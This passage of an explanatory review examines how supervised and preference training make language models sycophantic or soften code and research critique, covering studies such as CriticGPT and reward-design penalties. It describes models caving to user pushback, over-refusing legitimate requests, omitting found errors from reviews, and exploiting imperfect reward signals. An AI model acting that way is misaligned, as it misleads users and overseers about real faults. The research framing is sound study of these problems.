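To find out which data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues examined the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent each token. They ran each of 450 questions from the opinion test twice, once with the answer letter that agreed with the user and once with the other letter. They then subtracted the second set of activations from the first and averaged the differences to get a direction, v, that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. The agreeing answer was A in exactly half the questions, so v could not simply represent a letter.

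They then added a multiple of v to the final models' activations while the models answered 20 new prompts, most of which invited flattery or false agreement. A judge's sycophancy rating, out of 100, rose from 23 to about 50 for SmolLM3 and from about 22 to 42 for Tülu 3. For OLMo 3 it rose only from 27 to 28, though adding v at a different layer had a somewhat larger effect.

Finally, they scored samples of the training data:

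s(x) = (average activation for text x − average for all sampled training data) · v

The dot means a projection, which measures how far the text's activations point along v. The average scores for SFT and preference data were equal for SmolLM3 and similar for the other two models, with preference data a little higher for OLMo 3 and SFT data a little higher for Tülu 3. But SmolLM3 was trained on 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, OLMo 3 on 17 times as many, and Tülu 3 on 7 times as many. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were also SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that exposure to sycophancy may be greatest during SFT.

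They call these scores suggestive, not causally definitive. A high score means a text activates the direction, but only retraining without that text would show whether it made the model sycophantic. The top datasets give some reason to doubt that high-scoring texts have this effect. OLMo 3's top dataset consists of school maths problems about invented people, such as a beef farmer named Mr. Johnson who weighs his herd to check a news report. The researchers noticed that high-scoring texts often contain named people and words like "pleased" and "glad", so v may partly detect a cheerful style.

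Comparing the number of examples is also misleading because in preference training, unlike in SFT, the model learns from the difference between a chosen answer and a rejected one. The gap between their scores therefore matters more than the average. Yang and colleagues found that chosen answers scored slightly higher for sycophancy than rejected ones in all three models. By this measure, preference training did favour sycophancy, even though several of the behavioural scores fell.

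### Why studies disagree about the stage

Preference training had a much larger effect in an experiment on the same OLMo 3 model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. A user then objected with one of 11 messages, ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." OLMo 3 abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after preference training.

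The researchers traced most of this to how the developers had built the preference data. For nearly half the pairs, the developers took the chosen answer from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Nobody had compared the answers, because the developers assumed the larger model's would be better. The larger model was also 22.5 times as likely to give way to the user. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. When the labels were swapped, making the small model's answers the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

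This is stronger causal evidence than a comparison of checkpoints, because the researchers changed only which answer counted as better. But it doesn't show that raters like flattery. A judge model classified the chosen answers as agreeing with the user's stance in 5.9% of cases, and the rejected ones in 6.4%. Hardly any of the pairs contained a user correcting the model.

The model seems to have picked up the larger model's habit from many small differences between ordinary answers. Removing the 60,000 examples that an activation-based method marked as most suspicious did not reduce the sycophancy, which is another reason to be careful with Yang and colleagues' data scores.

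In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept the preference pairs unchanged but penalised models during training for using an internal representation of sycophancy to prefer one answer over another. This reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so what happens during preference training matters in models larger than the three Yang and colleagues tested.

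Blank and colleagues also saw Tülu 3's sycophancy fall slightly during preference training, which used a GPT model's judgments of answers from a pool of models. When they retrained it on pairs from the two Qwen models instead, its sycophancy rate more than doubled.

Differences between the tests probably explain part of the disagreement about OLMo 3. The rebuttals in SycEval name a wrong answer and sometimes include fabricated evidence, and OLMo 3 already gave way to 60% of them after SFT. Blank and colleagues' objections named no alternative answer and at most appealed to authority.

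In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that these two kinds of pressure affect different behaviours. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. All the pre-trained models already moved towards a claim in the prompt, and they gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger described as usually wrong. But they mostly kept their answers when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Models that had gone through later training dropped correct answers more often, even when the researchers compared answers held equally firmly.

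In Tülu 3, this second behaviour was strongest after SFT, and preference training reduced it. In OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, it grew at each stage. A programmer who disputes a reported hole in open_safe with "Are you sure?" applies the same kind of pressure, so preference training may make a reviewer more or less likely to back down, depending on the developer's recipe.

Yao and colleagues also warn that a model that rarely changes its answers isn't necessarily independent. A model switches only if the user's push is larger than the model's lead, which is how strongly it favours its own answer over the user's. If a user's claim shifts the log-odds by 2 towards a wrong answer, a model with a lead of 1 switches and a model with a lead of 4 does not, although the claim moved both equally. The later stages made the leads roughly 2 to 20 times as large, so some of the falls in the pushback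 rows above could reflect greater confidence rather than less deference.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models. They gave each model a short moral story and a verdict it had supposedly already reached, then had a user disagree. In most lines, the models gave way before SFT or preference training began. Later stages raised the average rate of giving way in some lines and lowered it in others, typically by about 11 percentage points.

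The pattern of which stories a model gave way on, however, formed partly during SFT and mostly by the end of preference training. For Tülu 3, using the checkpoint after preference training to predict the final model's pattern removed 85% of the remaining error, compared with 19% when using a different model built on the same pre-trained model. This is partly to be expected, since only one stage separates that checkpoint from the final model. But it still means that a reviewer's average frankness could stay the same during preference training while the kinds of fault it plays down change.

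### Preferences can enter through the examples

Tracing the problem to SFT doesn't rule out preference training as a cause, because preference-trained models write many of the SFT examples. Several of SmolLM3's SFT datasets have Qwen3-32B in their names, and that is the model whose habits Blank and colleagues passed on to OLMo 3. If raters taught one model to be agreeable and a second model learns by imitating it, the raters have influenced the second model through what Yang and colleagues count as SFT.

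Blank and colleagues provide some evidence that this route works. When they trained OLMo 3 to imitate the chosen answers without comparing them to rejected ones, it became more sycophantic, though the increase was less than half as large as with preference training.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such influence, because the companies behind the leading models don't publish their full training recipes. As a preliminary check, they scored 1,000 pairs of human-written Reddit replies in which readers had preferred one reply in each pair. The preferred replies scored well below both the SFT and the preference data.

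This does little to settle the question. The researchers note that human-written and model-written text differ in style, which shifts the scores. They consider the gap within each pair a cleaner measure. The preferred reply scored slightly higher on average, but it scored higher in only about 52% of pairs. The check also doesn't show what preference training did to the models that wrote the SFT examples.

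However the model picked up the habit, the developer chose the examples. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that responsibility lies more with developers' decisions about data than with users' tastes, and that efforts to prevent sycophancy should begin with the data for pre-training and SFT.

### A small change can come from a real push

These results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 1, which gives the direction in which preference training shifts a behaviour but not how much of it was there before. The theorem's base policy is the model after SFT, so it already includes anything SFT contributed.

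The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method used for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which has no separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the ideal trained model gives the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt:

r(chosen) − r(rejected) = (1/β) × [ln(π(chosen) / π_base(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected) / π_base(rejected))]

Here π is the trained model's probability for an answer and π_base is the base policy's. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the model directly to make the recorded choices likely. In the ideal case, DPO reaches the same policy as training a reward model and then optimising against that reward model.

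Tülu 3's opinion score shows how strong training pressure can produce a modest change when the score is already high. The score rose from 84.8% to 92.0%, so the odds of siding with the user roughly doubled, from 5.6 to 11.5. From a starting point of 50%, the same doubling would have raised the score to about 67%, a gain of 17 points instead of 7. This calculation treats the average as if it came from a single prompt. Where the score fell, the theorem implies that less sycophantic answers received higher rewards overall. This is plausible because Shapira and colleagues found that corrections received higher rewards than agreement on most prompts.

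### What carries over to critique

None of the three tests involves reviewing code or an experiment. SycEval comes closest to a dispute over a fault the model has already reported, and the Reddit posts come closest to telling people they are wrong. Neither measures whether a model points out a fault nobody has mentioned, which a good review of open_safe must do. In one of the 20 prompts used to check the internal direction, a user has renamed all the variables in a shared codebase after anime characters and wants approval. But the researchers gave those prompts only to the final models, so the answers can't show which stage mattered.

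The study also provides little evidence about human raters. A GPT model or a fixed rule chose the preferred answers in most of OLMo 3's preference data and all of Tülu 3's. SmolLM3 reused Tülu 3's preference data, partly with new answers from the two Qwen models, so the three models are not independent tests. None of this data resembles the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI suspected in the GPT-4o case.

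Results from reinforcement learning with a separate reward model may differ as well. Sharma and colleagues tracked a second Anthropic model, with 52 billion parameters, through such training. Its feedback became more biased, as Claude 2's had, and it deferred more to users' wrong answers, but its tendency to repeat users' mistakes showed no clear trend.

Even so, SFT could easily matter a lot for reviews. Suppose 40% of a pre-trained model's reviews are frank, and SFT on polite examples cuts that share to 5%. If the reward for mild reviews is then 1 higher than for frank ones, preference training at β = 1 lowers the share to about 2%. SFT accounts for 35 of the 38 percentage points lost, although preference training removed more than half of the remaining frank reviews. If the reward were instead 1 higher for frank reviews, the share would recover only to about 12.5% at β = 1, and to 51%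 at β = 3.

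## The case that a better reward restores critique

Preference training makes whatever raters reward more common, so a developer who rewards accurate fault-finding should get sharper reviews from the same method. Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 1 applies whether the reward favors frank or mild reviews. If the reward for frank reviews is 1 higher than for mild ones instead of 1 lower, a base policy that is frank 40% of the time becomes frank 64% of the time at β = 1 and 93% of the time at β = 3.

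The practical difficulty is that raters can reward a real finding only if they can tell it from an invented one, and in technical work they often can't. OpenAI's 2024 attempt to work around this is still the most detailed test of whether a better reward restores critique.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

In June 2024 OpenAI published CriticGPT, the model that caught the hole in the /safedir check. OpenAI built it to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. McAleese and colleagues expected models to become so capable that even experts could not reliably judge their answers, which would undermine RLHF. They trained the critic with RLHF too, starting from the same GPT-4-family checkpoint as ChatGPT.

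Contractors first took answers that ChatGPT had written, usually Python code, and added a subtle bug to each. They then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review. To keep the bugs hard to find, the researchers asked the contractors to run an existing critic on the edited code and check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

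The same contractor then compared four critiques of the edited code, three from models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug, and gave each an overall mark. The instructions were to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks.

A rater who already knows about a bug can reward reviews for finding it. Suppose a contractor deliberately put the startswith() check into open_safe. The contractor knows that the check lets /safedir_backup through, and can therefore tell that a mild review mentioning only "edge cases" misses the bug, however pleasant it is to read.

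The researchers next trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings, and used reinforcement learning to optimise the critic against it. Catching the planted bug therefore affected the reward only through those rankings, with no fixed bonus.

The last step is a search that runs each time someone uses the critic. The search program makes the critic quote a piece of the code, which forces it to comment on that piece. It samples four continuations, keeps the two with the highest reward, and repeats the process. From the resulting 28 critiques it picks the one with the highest value of:

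reward model's score + m × number of highlighted problems

The developer chooses m, the amount added to a critique's score for each problem it highlights. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and highlights two problems, and another scores 1.6 and highlights four. At m = 0.1 the totals are 2.2 and 2.0, so the first critique wins. At m = 0.3 they are 2.6 and 2.8, so the second wins. By raising m, the developer can therefore get more findings, but also more false ones, without retraining the model.

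### What CriticGPT found

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on natural errors, which ChatGPT had made by itself and an earlier rater had caught. On natural errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of other contractors in 63% of comparisons, and to ChatGPT's critiques also in 63%. They did not know who had written each critique, but their overall judgment included style, so these figures do not measure how many more bugs CriticGPT found.

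Even without the search, the critic missed fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT did. The researchers estimated, using an extrapolation they called "naive", that getting the same improvement from a larger model would take about 30 times as much pre-training compute. The estimate applies to the kind of bug the critic was trained on.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

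The two percentages have different bases, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. A confident critique may also have swayed some contractors. Still, ordinary ratings had clearly rewarded some seriously flawed answers. The contractors did not confirm a serious problem in the other 76% of flagged answers, so many of the critic's flags were minor or false alarms.

The strongest support for blaming the ratings comes from a change to the training data. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on critiques of unmodified code, the critics did much worse at finding both planted and natural bugs, though GPT-4 graded this comparison instead of human raters. The method was still RLHF, but the raters no longer had a known bug to check against. The researchers suspect that this made the ratings less consistent and the reward model worse, and they did measure lower agreement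 between contractors on unmodified code.

ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic, also caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did. This is some evidence against the idea that ordinary preference training badly suppresses critique. A prompt that asks only for problems may be enough to overcome much of a chat model's reluctance to criticise. The researchers think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, but also because some lacked specialist knowledge and some bugs were very hard.

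Invented problems and nitpicks were less common in CriticGPT's critiques than in ChatGPT's, but much more common than in critiques written by people. CriticGPT's review of the /safedir code, for example, also criticized the function for opening files only for reading. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's drafts wrote critiques that caught about as many real problems as CriticGPT did alone and included fewer false ones.

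### Why the critic became more conservative

On natural errors, the critic without the search could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, even though its training was meant to improve critique. McAleese and colleagues explain that the critic had become more conservative, with much higher precision but lower recall, and that it had received less training compute than ChatGPT.

A reward that penalises false findings can easily produce this caution, even if raters don't dislike blunt criticism. Suppose a real finding adds 1 to a critique's reward and a false one subtracts 1. Reporting a suspicion then raises the expected reward whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a false finding subtracts 3, the threshold rises to 75%. A critic with ten suspicions, each 60% likely to be right, would report all ten under the first reward and none under the second, although about six of them are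 real.

To check the other explanation, the researchers trained a version of ChatGPT on part of its usual data, with a similar amount of training to CriticGPT. The critic without the search had higher precision and recall on natural errors than this version, so the critique data worked better than ordinary chat data. Both models had gone through preference training, so the comparison doesn't measure how frank the model was before that training.

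A further cause, according to an appendix, is that the critic had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Rewarding a model for finding the bugs that contractors tend to plant can teach it to ignore others. With the search, the critic was again more comprehensive than ChatGPT, which suggests it could still produce many of the findings it had been leaving out.

McAleese and colleagues tested mostly short pieces of code in single files. Their critics also failed to help people choose between correct and incorrect solutions to hard competition problems. They trained the critics only on requests for critiques, so the study does not show whether an ordinary chat model would point out a fault unprompted when a programmer who is proud of their code asks for help with something else.

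### A reviewer for everyday use

OpenAI made caution an explicit aim when it built a reviewer for working programmers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a reviewer trained as part of the company's GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max models. Unlike CriticGPT, it can read the whole codebase and run code. They accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a noisy reviewer. They want findings that maximise:

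P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the hole in open_safe would cause 100 hours of work if the code shipped, checking the report takes 15 minutes, and the trust lost through a false alarm is equivalent to an hour of work. The report is then worth making if it has more than about a 1% chance of being right. For an unclear error message that would waste half an hour, the chance has to be above 83%. A reviewer that follows this rule would report the hole in open_safe but leave out many smaller faults.

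These omissions count as softened critique, but the programmer can undo them. The programmer can tell OpenAI's reviewer to report only the most critical and certain problems, as many findings as possible, or something in between.

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) a day from outside OpenAI. When it left a comment, authors changed their code in 52.7% of cases, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. These figures are modest evidence that authors don't always punish criticism of their own work. But the reviewer had already learned to avoid comments likely to annoy authors, and people who react to comments may differ from those who don't.

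Trębacz and colleagues use different standards for reviewing programmers' code and for the automated checks that help train code-writing models. The training checks can be over-sensitive, because catching mistakes matters more there than avoiding false alarms. A developer who used one reward for both could end up with a reviewer that raises too many false alarms for programmers or catches too few mistakes for training.

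Code review agents still miss most defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports that the best agent it tested found about a third of the known defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. A score that low could result from inability, a reward that favors caution, or both.

### Rewarding findings that work

Some newer critic models are trained without anyone rating their tone. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a critic reviewed another model's solution to a programming problem, and that model then revised its code. The critic earned a reward of 1 if the revised code passed every test and 0 otherwise, so praise earned no reward of its own.

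Before this stage, the critic was trained with SFT on critiques written by a model that could see how the code had failed its tests. The table gives results on a set of hard competition problems, as percentages of all solutions.

| Feedback | Passing at the end | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Untrained model's critique | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
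| Critic after SFT | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| The same critic, three rounds | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |

Compared with SFT, reinforcement learning raised the share of solutions that were repaired by 1.2 percentage points and cut the share that went from correct to incorrect by 2.2 points. Most of the gain therefore came from giving fewer critiques that led the other model to break correct code. Most solutions still failed after the critic's feedback, and the method needs tests. This kind of reward also reinforces advice that happens to work, even if the critic never explains the fault in a way a person could learn from.

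Preference training can also correct vagueness left over from SFT. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained small critics to advise AI agents fixing bugs in real software. They first had the critics imitate critiques by a teacher model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a sample, 67% of the teacher's critiques pointed in the right direction and gave specific guidance, compared with 29% of the student's. Another 53% of the student's critiques pointed in the right direction but were too vague.

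The researchers then sampled ten critiques at a time from the student, asked a model to pick the best and worst for correctness and clarity, and trained the student on these pairs with DPO. This second stage raised the share of bugs that the six agents fixed by a further 0.6 to 5.0 percentage points. With the full training, the agents fixed 5.6 to 16.0 points more than they did without a critic. Preference training after SFT therefore made critique more useful, as this view predicts. But only other models read the critiques, so the critic never had to give a person disappointing feedback.

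A separate problem is how large the reward for finding a fault should be. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) gave models a Python function and asked whether it was correct. A model earned a reward of b for answering "correct", whether or not that was true. It earned r for answering "buggy" only if it also gave an input on which the function failed. Calling a buggy program correct was like writing a mild review that always gets a decent mark.

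If a model's bug reports hold up with probability p, each attempt earns p × r on average, compared with a certain b for the easy answer. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore predicted that bug reports would survive training when:

p × r / b > 1

With p = 0.7 and b = 1, r has to be above about 1.43. In the experiments, two small code models almost stopped reporting bugs when trained at a ratio of 0.95 but kept reporting them at a ratio of 2. At 1.25, reports first fell nearly to zero and were still recovering when training ended. The drop was partly because half the programs were correct, and learning to say "correct" about those carried over to the buggy ones.

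Rewarding bug-finding too heavily was also harmful. At a ratio of 3, the two models flagged 93% and 87% of buggy programs, but they accepted only 45% and 52% of correct programs, down from 80% and 74% before training. If half of all programs are buggy, only about 63% of the first model's bug reports would be right. At a ratio of 2, the models still accepted 79% and 78% of correct programs.

Checking each finding also mattered. On logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checked reward with one given randomly for the critical verdict, initially at the same average rate. In nine matched pairs of runs with a ratio below 1, models stayed honest in five of the checked runs and ended in between in two, while all nine random runs collapsed. Under the checked reward, the models' attempts improved during training, and this sometimes rescued honesty. A reward for merely sounding critical would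 resemble the random reward.

The models were small, each had only one run on code for most of the ratios, and the researchers deliberately rewarded a verdict of "correct" without running tests that could have settled the question. The result is useful mainly because it predicts that a badly set reward can either stop a critic from reporting faults or make it invent them.

### From code to experiments

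Training on planted bugs can also teach a model to examine research code. *BuggyMLE* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on machine-learning projects that contain such bugs. In one project, the bug added random noise to the final predictions without affecting the validation scores that a researcher would normally watch. The trained agent went straight to the code that submitted the predictions, while the untrained model kept adjusting the project in response to chance changes in the scores.

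This comes closer to criticising an experiment than most code review does. But a bug of this kind has a definite fix, while the missing control group in the deception experiment does not show up as an error in any file. Someone would also have to plant design faults, for example by removing the control group from a sound study and rating reviews on whether they mention that it is missing.

How developers create the faults also matters. *BugPilot* (2025) found that bugs a model introduced by accident while adding features to a program were more efficient training data than bugs it introduced on purpose. This supports McAleese and colleagues' worry that planted bugs differ from natural ones.

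Training a model specifically to review papers does not guarantee that it will review them well. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), two open reviewers tuned on machine-learning papers caught only 1.7% and 2.8% of the errors planted by researchers in papers from that field. The best systems in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with structured instructions, caught 57–73% of even the subtle errors. Much of the gap probably comes from the general ability of the underlying models, but the results also show that preference-trained chat models can find many faults when given good instructions.

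A reviewer can also find an error and leave it out of the review. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter reviewer that caught 27% of planted errors, more than the other systems in that test. Some of its failures were errors it had identified in its working log but left out of the final review. A reward based only on the final review can penalise this omission if the grader knows about the error.

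### From an agreement penalty to an omission penalty

Developers can also keep an existing reward and subtract something from it. Shapira and colleagues worked out the smallest correction that stops preference training from increasing sycophancy. For prompts in which the user holds a false belief, the corrected reward is:

corrected reward = r − λ × A

A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. Theorem 6 gives the right size of the penalty for each prompt:

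λ = max{0, (1/β) × ln(m_agree / m_correct)}

Here m_agree and m_correct are the averages of e^(β × r) over the base policy's agreeing and correcting answers. If agreement has no advantage, the logarithm is zero or negative and there is no penalty. Otherwise, the penalty returns the rate of agreement to the base policy's rate. The resulting policy is the closest, in KL divergence, to the model that ordinary training would have produced, among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy.

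Suppose 60% of the base policy's answers agree with the user and 40% correct the user. Half of the agreeing answers get a reward of 1 and half get 2, while half of the correcting answers get 0 and half get 1. At β = 1, m_agree is (2.72 + 7.39) / 2 ≈ 5.05 and m_correct is (1 + 2.72) / 2 ≈ 1.86. Without a penalty, training would raise agreement from 60% to about 80%. The formula gives a penalty of λ = ln(5.05 / 1.86) ≈ 1, and subtracting 1 from the reward of every agreeing answer brings agreement back to 60%.

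The penalty leaves the other effects of training in place. In this example, the better corrections rise from half of all corrections to 73%, just as they would without the penalty. If raters preferred those corrections because they explained the mistake more clearly, the model would still learn to explain mistakes more clearly.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with a single λ for all prompts that contain a false belief, because a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. This version keeps agreement at the base policy's level on average. They cite earlier experiments in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N, but they did not test whether their minimal penalty preserves the other benefits of training better than cruder methods do.

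The penalty also cannot restore frankness that was missing before preference training. If SFT has already cut the share of frank reviews to 5%, as in the earlier example, a penalty that only prevents a further fall leaves it at 5%. Raising it to 50% requires multiplying the odds by 19, which at β = 1 takes an extra reward of ln 19, or about 2.9, for frank reviews. Yang and colleagues' argument about earlier training is strongest here as an objection to relying on the reward alone.

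A version for critique would need a different signal from A, because a review can omit a fault without agreeing with anything the author believes. One possibility is:

corrected reward = r − λ × missed faults − μ × false findings

The second penalty is necessary because a critic could otherwise avoid missing any faults by reporting everything. Bottman and Oblomkov's runs at a ratio of 3 show what can happen when the reward favours finding faults too heavily. The training data would also have to include sound code and sound experiments, so that a review with no objections could earn the full reward.

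Counting missed faults requires a list of the real ones, and such lists are hard to complete. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) went through the same 50 pull requests several times, and each pass found real issues that the previous one had missed, with no sign of an end. It also found 41 groups of concerns that at least three review tools had raised but the reference list lacked. Suppose a change has eight real faults, the list has five of them, and a critic reports all eight. Its measured precision would be 63% although its true precision is 100%, and μ would penalise it for three correct findings.

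Planted bugs give the grader at least one known fault, but the code may contain others. To judge findings that are not on a list of known faults, *CIVER* (2026) proposes a verifier that checks how its score for a critique changes when the code changes. If the critique is sound, repairing the alleged fault should change the score a lot, and an unrelated edit should hardly change it. The verifier could tell defective code from its repaired version in 77% of matched pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

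*Sphinx* (2026) takes a simpler approach and rewards a reviewer for covering a checklist of points drawn from the code change, with a limit on length. All such signals are imperfect, and a model can learn to exploit their errors during training. Shapira and colleagues raise the same concern about any practical detector of agreement, since users often only imply their beliefs and an answer can endorse those beliefs through which points it mentions.

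### Safe answers in place of refusals

Besides softening reviews, a model may refuse a review that looks like help with an attack. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed the reward for such requests in GPT-5. Earlier models, such as o3, had learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. As a result, o3 gave full calculations for igniting a firework charge when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused the same calculations when the request began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen".

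The newer method grades the answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score is lower for more severe breaches of OpenAI's content policy, so a seriously unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a safe alternative or a clear explanation of a refusal. A flat refusal is safe but scores low for helpfulness, so training rewards the model for offering whatever help it safely can.

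Suppose a frank review of open_safe scores 0.9 for helpfulness, a mild one 0.4, and a refusal with some general advice 0.2. If the judge considers all three safe, the frank review earns by far the highest reward. But if the judge gives the frank review a safety score of 0.4 because it contains a working path, its reward falls to 0.36, below the mild review's 0.40. It needs a safety score above 0.44 to beat the mild review. As with the subtracted harm penalty discussed earlier, an overcautious judge would produce softened reviews here, not refusals.

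OpenAI deliberately trains the model to give high-level guidance on restricted topics without operational detail. That is sensible for explosives, but in a security review it could leave out how an attack would work, which the programmer needs to know.

To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts from ChatGPT users on topics related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of answers safe from the version trained with the new method, compared with 87% from the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons, the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%, and the two tied in the rest. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, though those models differ in many other ways.

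The new method helped most on requests that an automated grader classed as malicious, where it raised the helpfulness score of safe answers by more than a full point on a scale from 1 to 4. The improvement was small on harmless and dual-use requests. The grader tended to class borderline requests as malicious, and Yuan and colleagues mention "exploit this buffer overflow" as a request with debatable intent, so the group that gained most may include some requests from security professionals. None of these results is specifically about code review, and the helpfulness scores leave out any answer the grader classed as unsafe, which could include a frank review with a working attack.

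### Thinking through the attack first

A reviewer has to think like an attacker to find the hole in open_safe, and a model that avoids such thoughts may refuse too early or miss it. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, examined the reasoning that several open models write before they answer. On harmful requests, the models seldom explored a harmful line of thought, and when they did, their answers tended to become harmful too. Kim and Kumar conclude that the models often use this reasoning only to confirm a decision they have already made.

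SEAR-1.5B is a small model trained to explore harmful possibilities in its reasoning and still give a safe answer. On harmful requests, the model earned a reward for how harmful its reasoning was, as measured by an automated moderation service and capped at 0.3. It also earned a reward of 1 minus the harmfulness score of its answer. On ordinary requests, it earned a reward for being helpful.

The researchers first applied the sum of the two rewards for harmful requests to the whole text. The harmful reasoning kept growing and spread to ordinary requests, where the answers became less helpful. They then skipped examples whose answers were already fully safe, but this made the reasoning less harmful, which defeated the purpose. Training worked when they applied the reasoning score only to the reasoning and the answer score only to the answer.

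Kim and Kumar measured the trade-off by combining the share of attacks a model resisted with the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it did not refuse. They squared the two shares, averaged the squares and took the square root. SEAR-1.5B scored 0.930, against 0.892 for the same starting model trained with only the answer reward and 0.909 for an earlier safety-trained model with 7 billion parameters. For example, a model that resisted 95% of attacks and answered 91% of harmless requests would score 0.930.

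The improvement is moderate, and it comes from a model far smaller than the ones people use for serious reviews. The compliance measure counts every answer that is not a refusal, so a vague review of open_safe would score as well as a frank one. Kim and Kumar suggest that other kinds of exploration might work better than pursuing the most harmful line of thought. For code review, a natural candidate would be to reward reasoning that finds an input that actually breaks the code.

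### Written principles

These rewards depend on written rules about what the model may say. Under OpenAI's earlier policy, models had to refuse requests that sought, or too closely resembled, "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. According to Yuan and colleagues, the company replaced this in 2025 with a test of "meaningful facilitation", which depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model should still refuse to give otherwise allowed information if the user states a clear intent to cause harm.

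The newer test leaves more room for a frank review, because showing programmers how their own unfinished function can be defeated gives an intruder very little help. Its implications for a working attack on widely used software are less clear, since step-by-step guidance and troubleshooting can count as facilitation under the policy.

OpenAI uses the policy at two stages of training. During supervised fine-tuning, the developers add the policy to the request and have a model reason about it and answer. They then remove the policy from the request and train on the reasoning and answer. During reinforcement learning, a reward model scores answers by how well they follow the policy.

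Anthropic's constitution for Claude addresses candour more directly. It warns against giving a watered-down answer without telling the user. This would rule out the softened review of open_safe, but would allow a review that reported a serious hole and openly withheld the working path. OpenAI's reward also gives credit for transparent refusals. A programmer who knows that something is missing can look for it elsewhere, such as through the verified access that some AI developers offer to security professionals.

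## The case that some lost critique is worth the protection

Developers deliberately hold back some technical critique. They argue that finding a flaw takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it, and that one harmful answer can do more damage than many lost reviews. In a 2026 post on the cybersecurity rules for its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic gives the example of scanning a codebase for vulnerabilities. Defenders scan their own software to find and repair flaws, but the same scan can be the first step of an attack.

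Criticism of laboratory work has the same problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the report on tests and risks that accompanied the model, describes how expert chemists probed it for possible misuse. They rated its help at or near a specialist's level in a few areas, including correcting known points of failure in a chemical synthesis and planning that covered "blind spots a scientific expert would miss". A good review tells an honest chemist why a procedure fails, but someone trying to make a weapon may need the same review.

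### When refusing is worth the cost

Suppose a full answer brings a benefit B if the user is honest and does harm H if the user is malicious, and the probability of misuse is p. A refusal brings neither. Answering is then worthwhile on average when:

(1 − p) × B > p × H

which we can rearrange as:

p < B / (B + H)

If the harm equals the benefit, the developer should answer whenever misuse is less likely than not. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the developer should refuse any request with more than a 1% chance of misuse, even one that is 98% likely to be honest.

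How much caution the rule justifies depends on H, which varies widely. H is tiny for a review of open_safe, so the developer should answer almost anyone who asks, but it is very large for a working attack on software that thousands of hospitals run.

The calculation also changes if a blocked user gets a weaker answer instead of nothing. B is then the benefit lost by switching to the weaker answer, and H is the harm the switch prevents. If the weaker answer keeps 80% of the benefit and prevents all of the harm, the threshold falls from 1%, based on the original ratio of 99, to about 0.2%. A developer with a good substitute can therefore reasonably block more requests, because a wrongly blocked user loses less.

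### Most of what a filter blocks is legitimate

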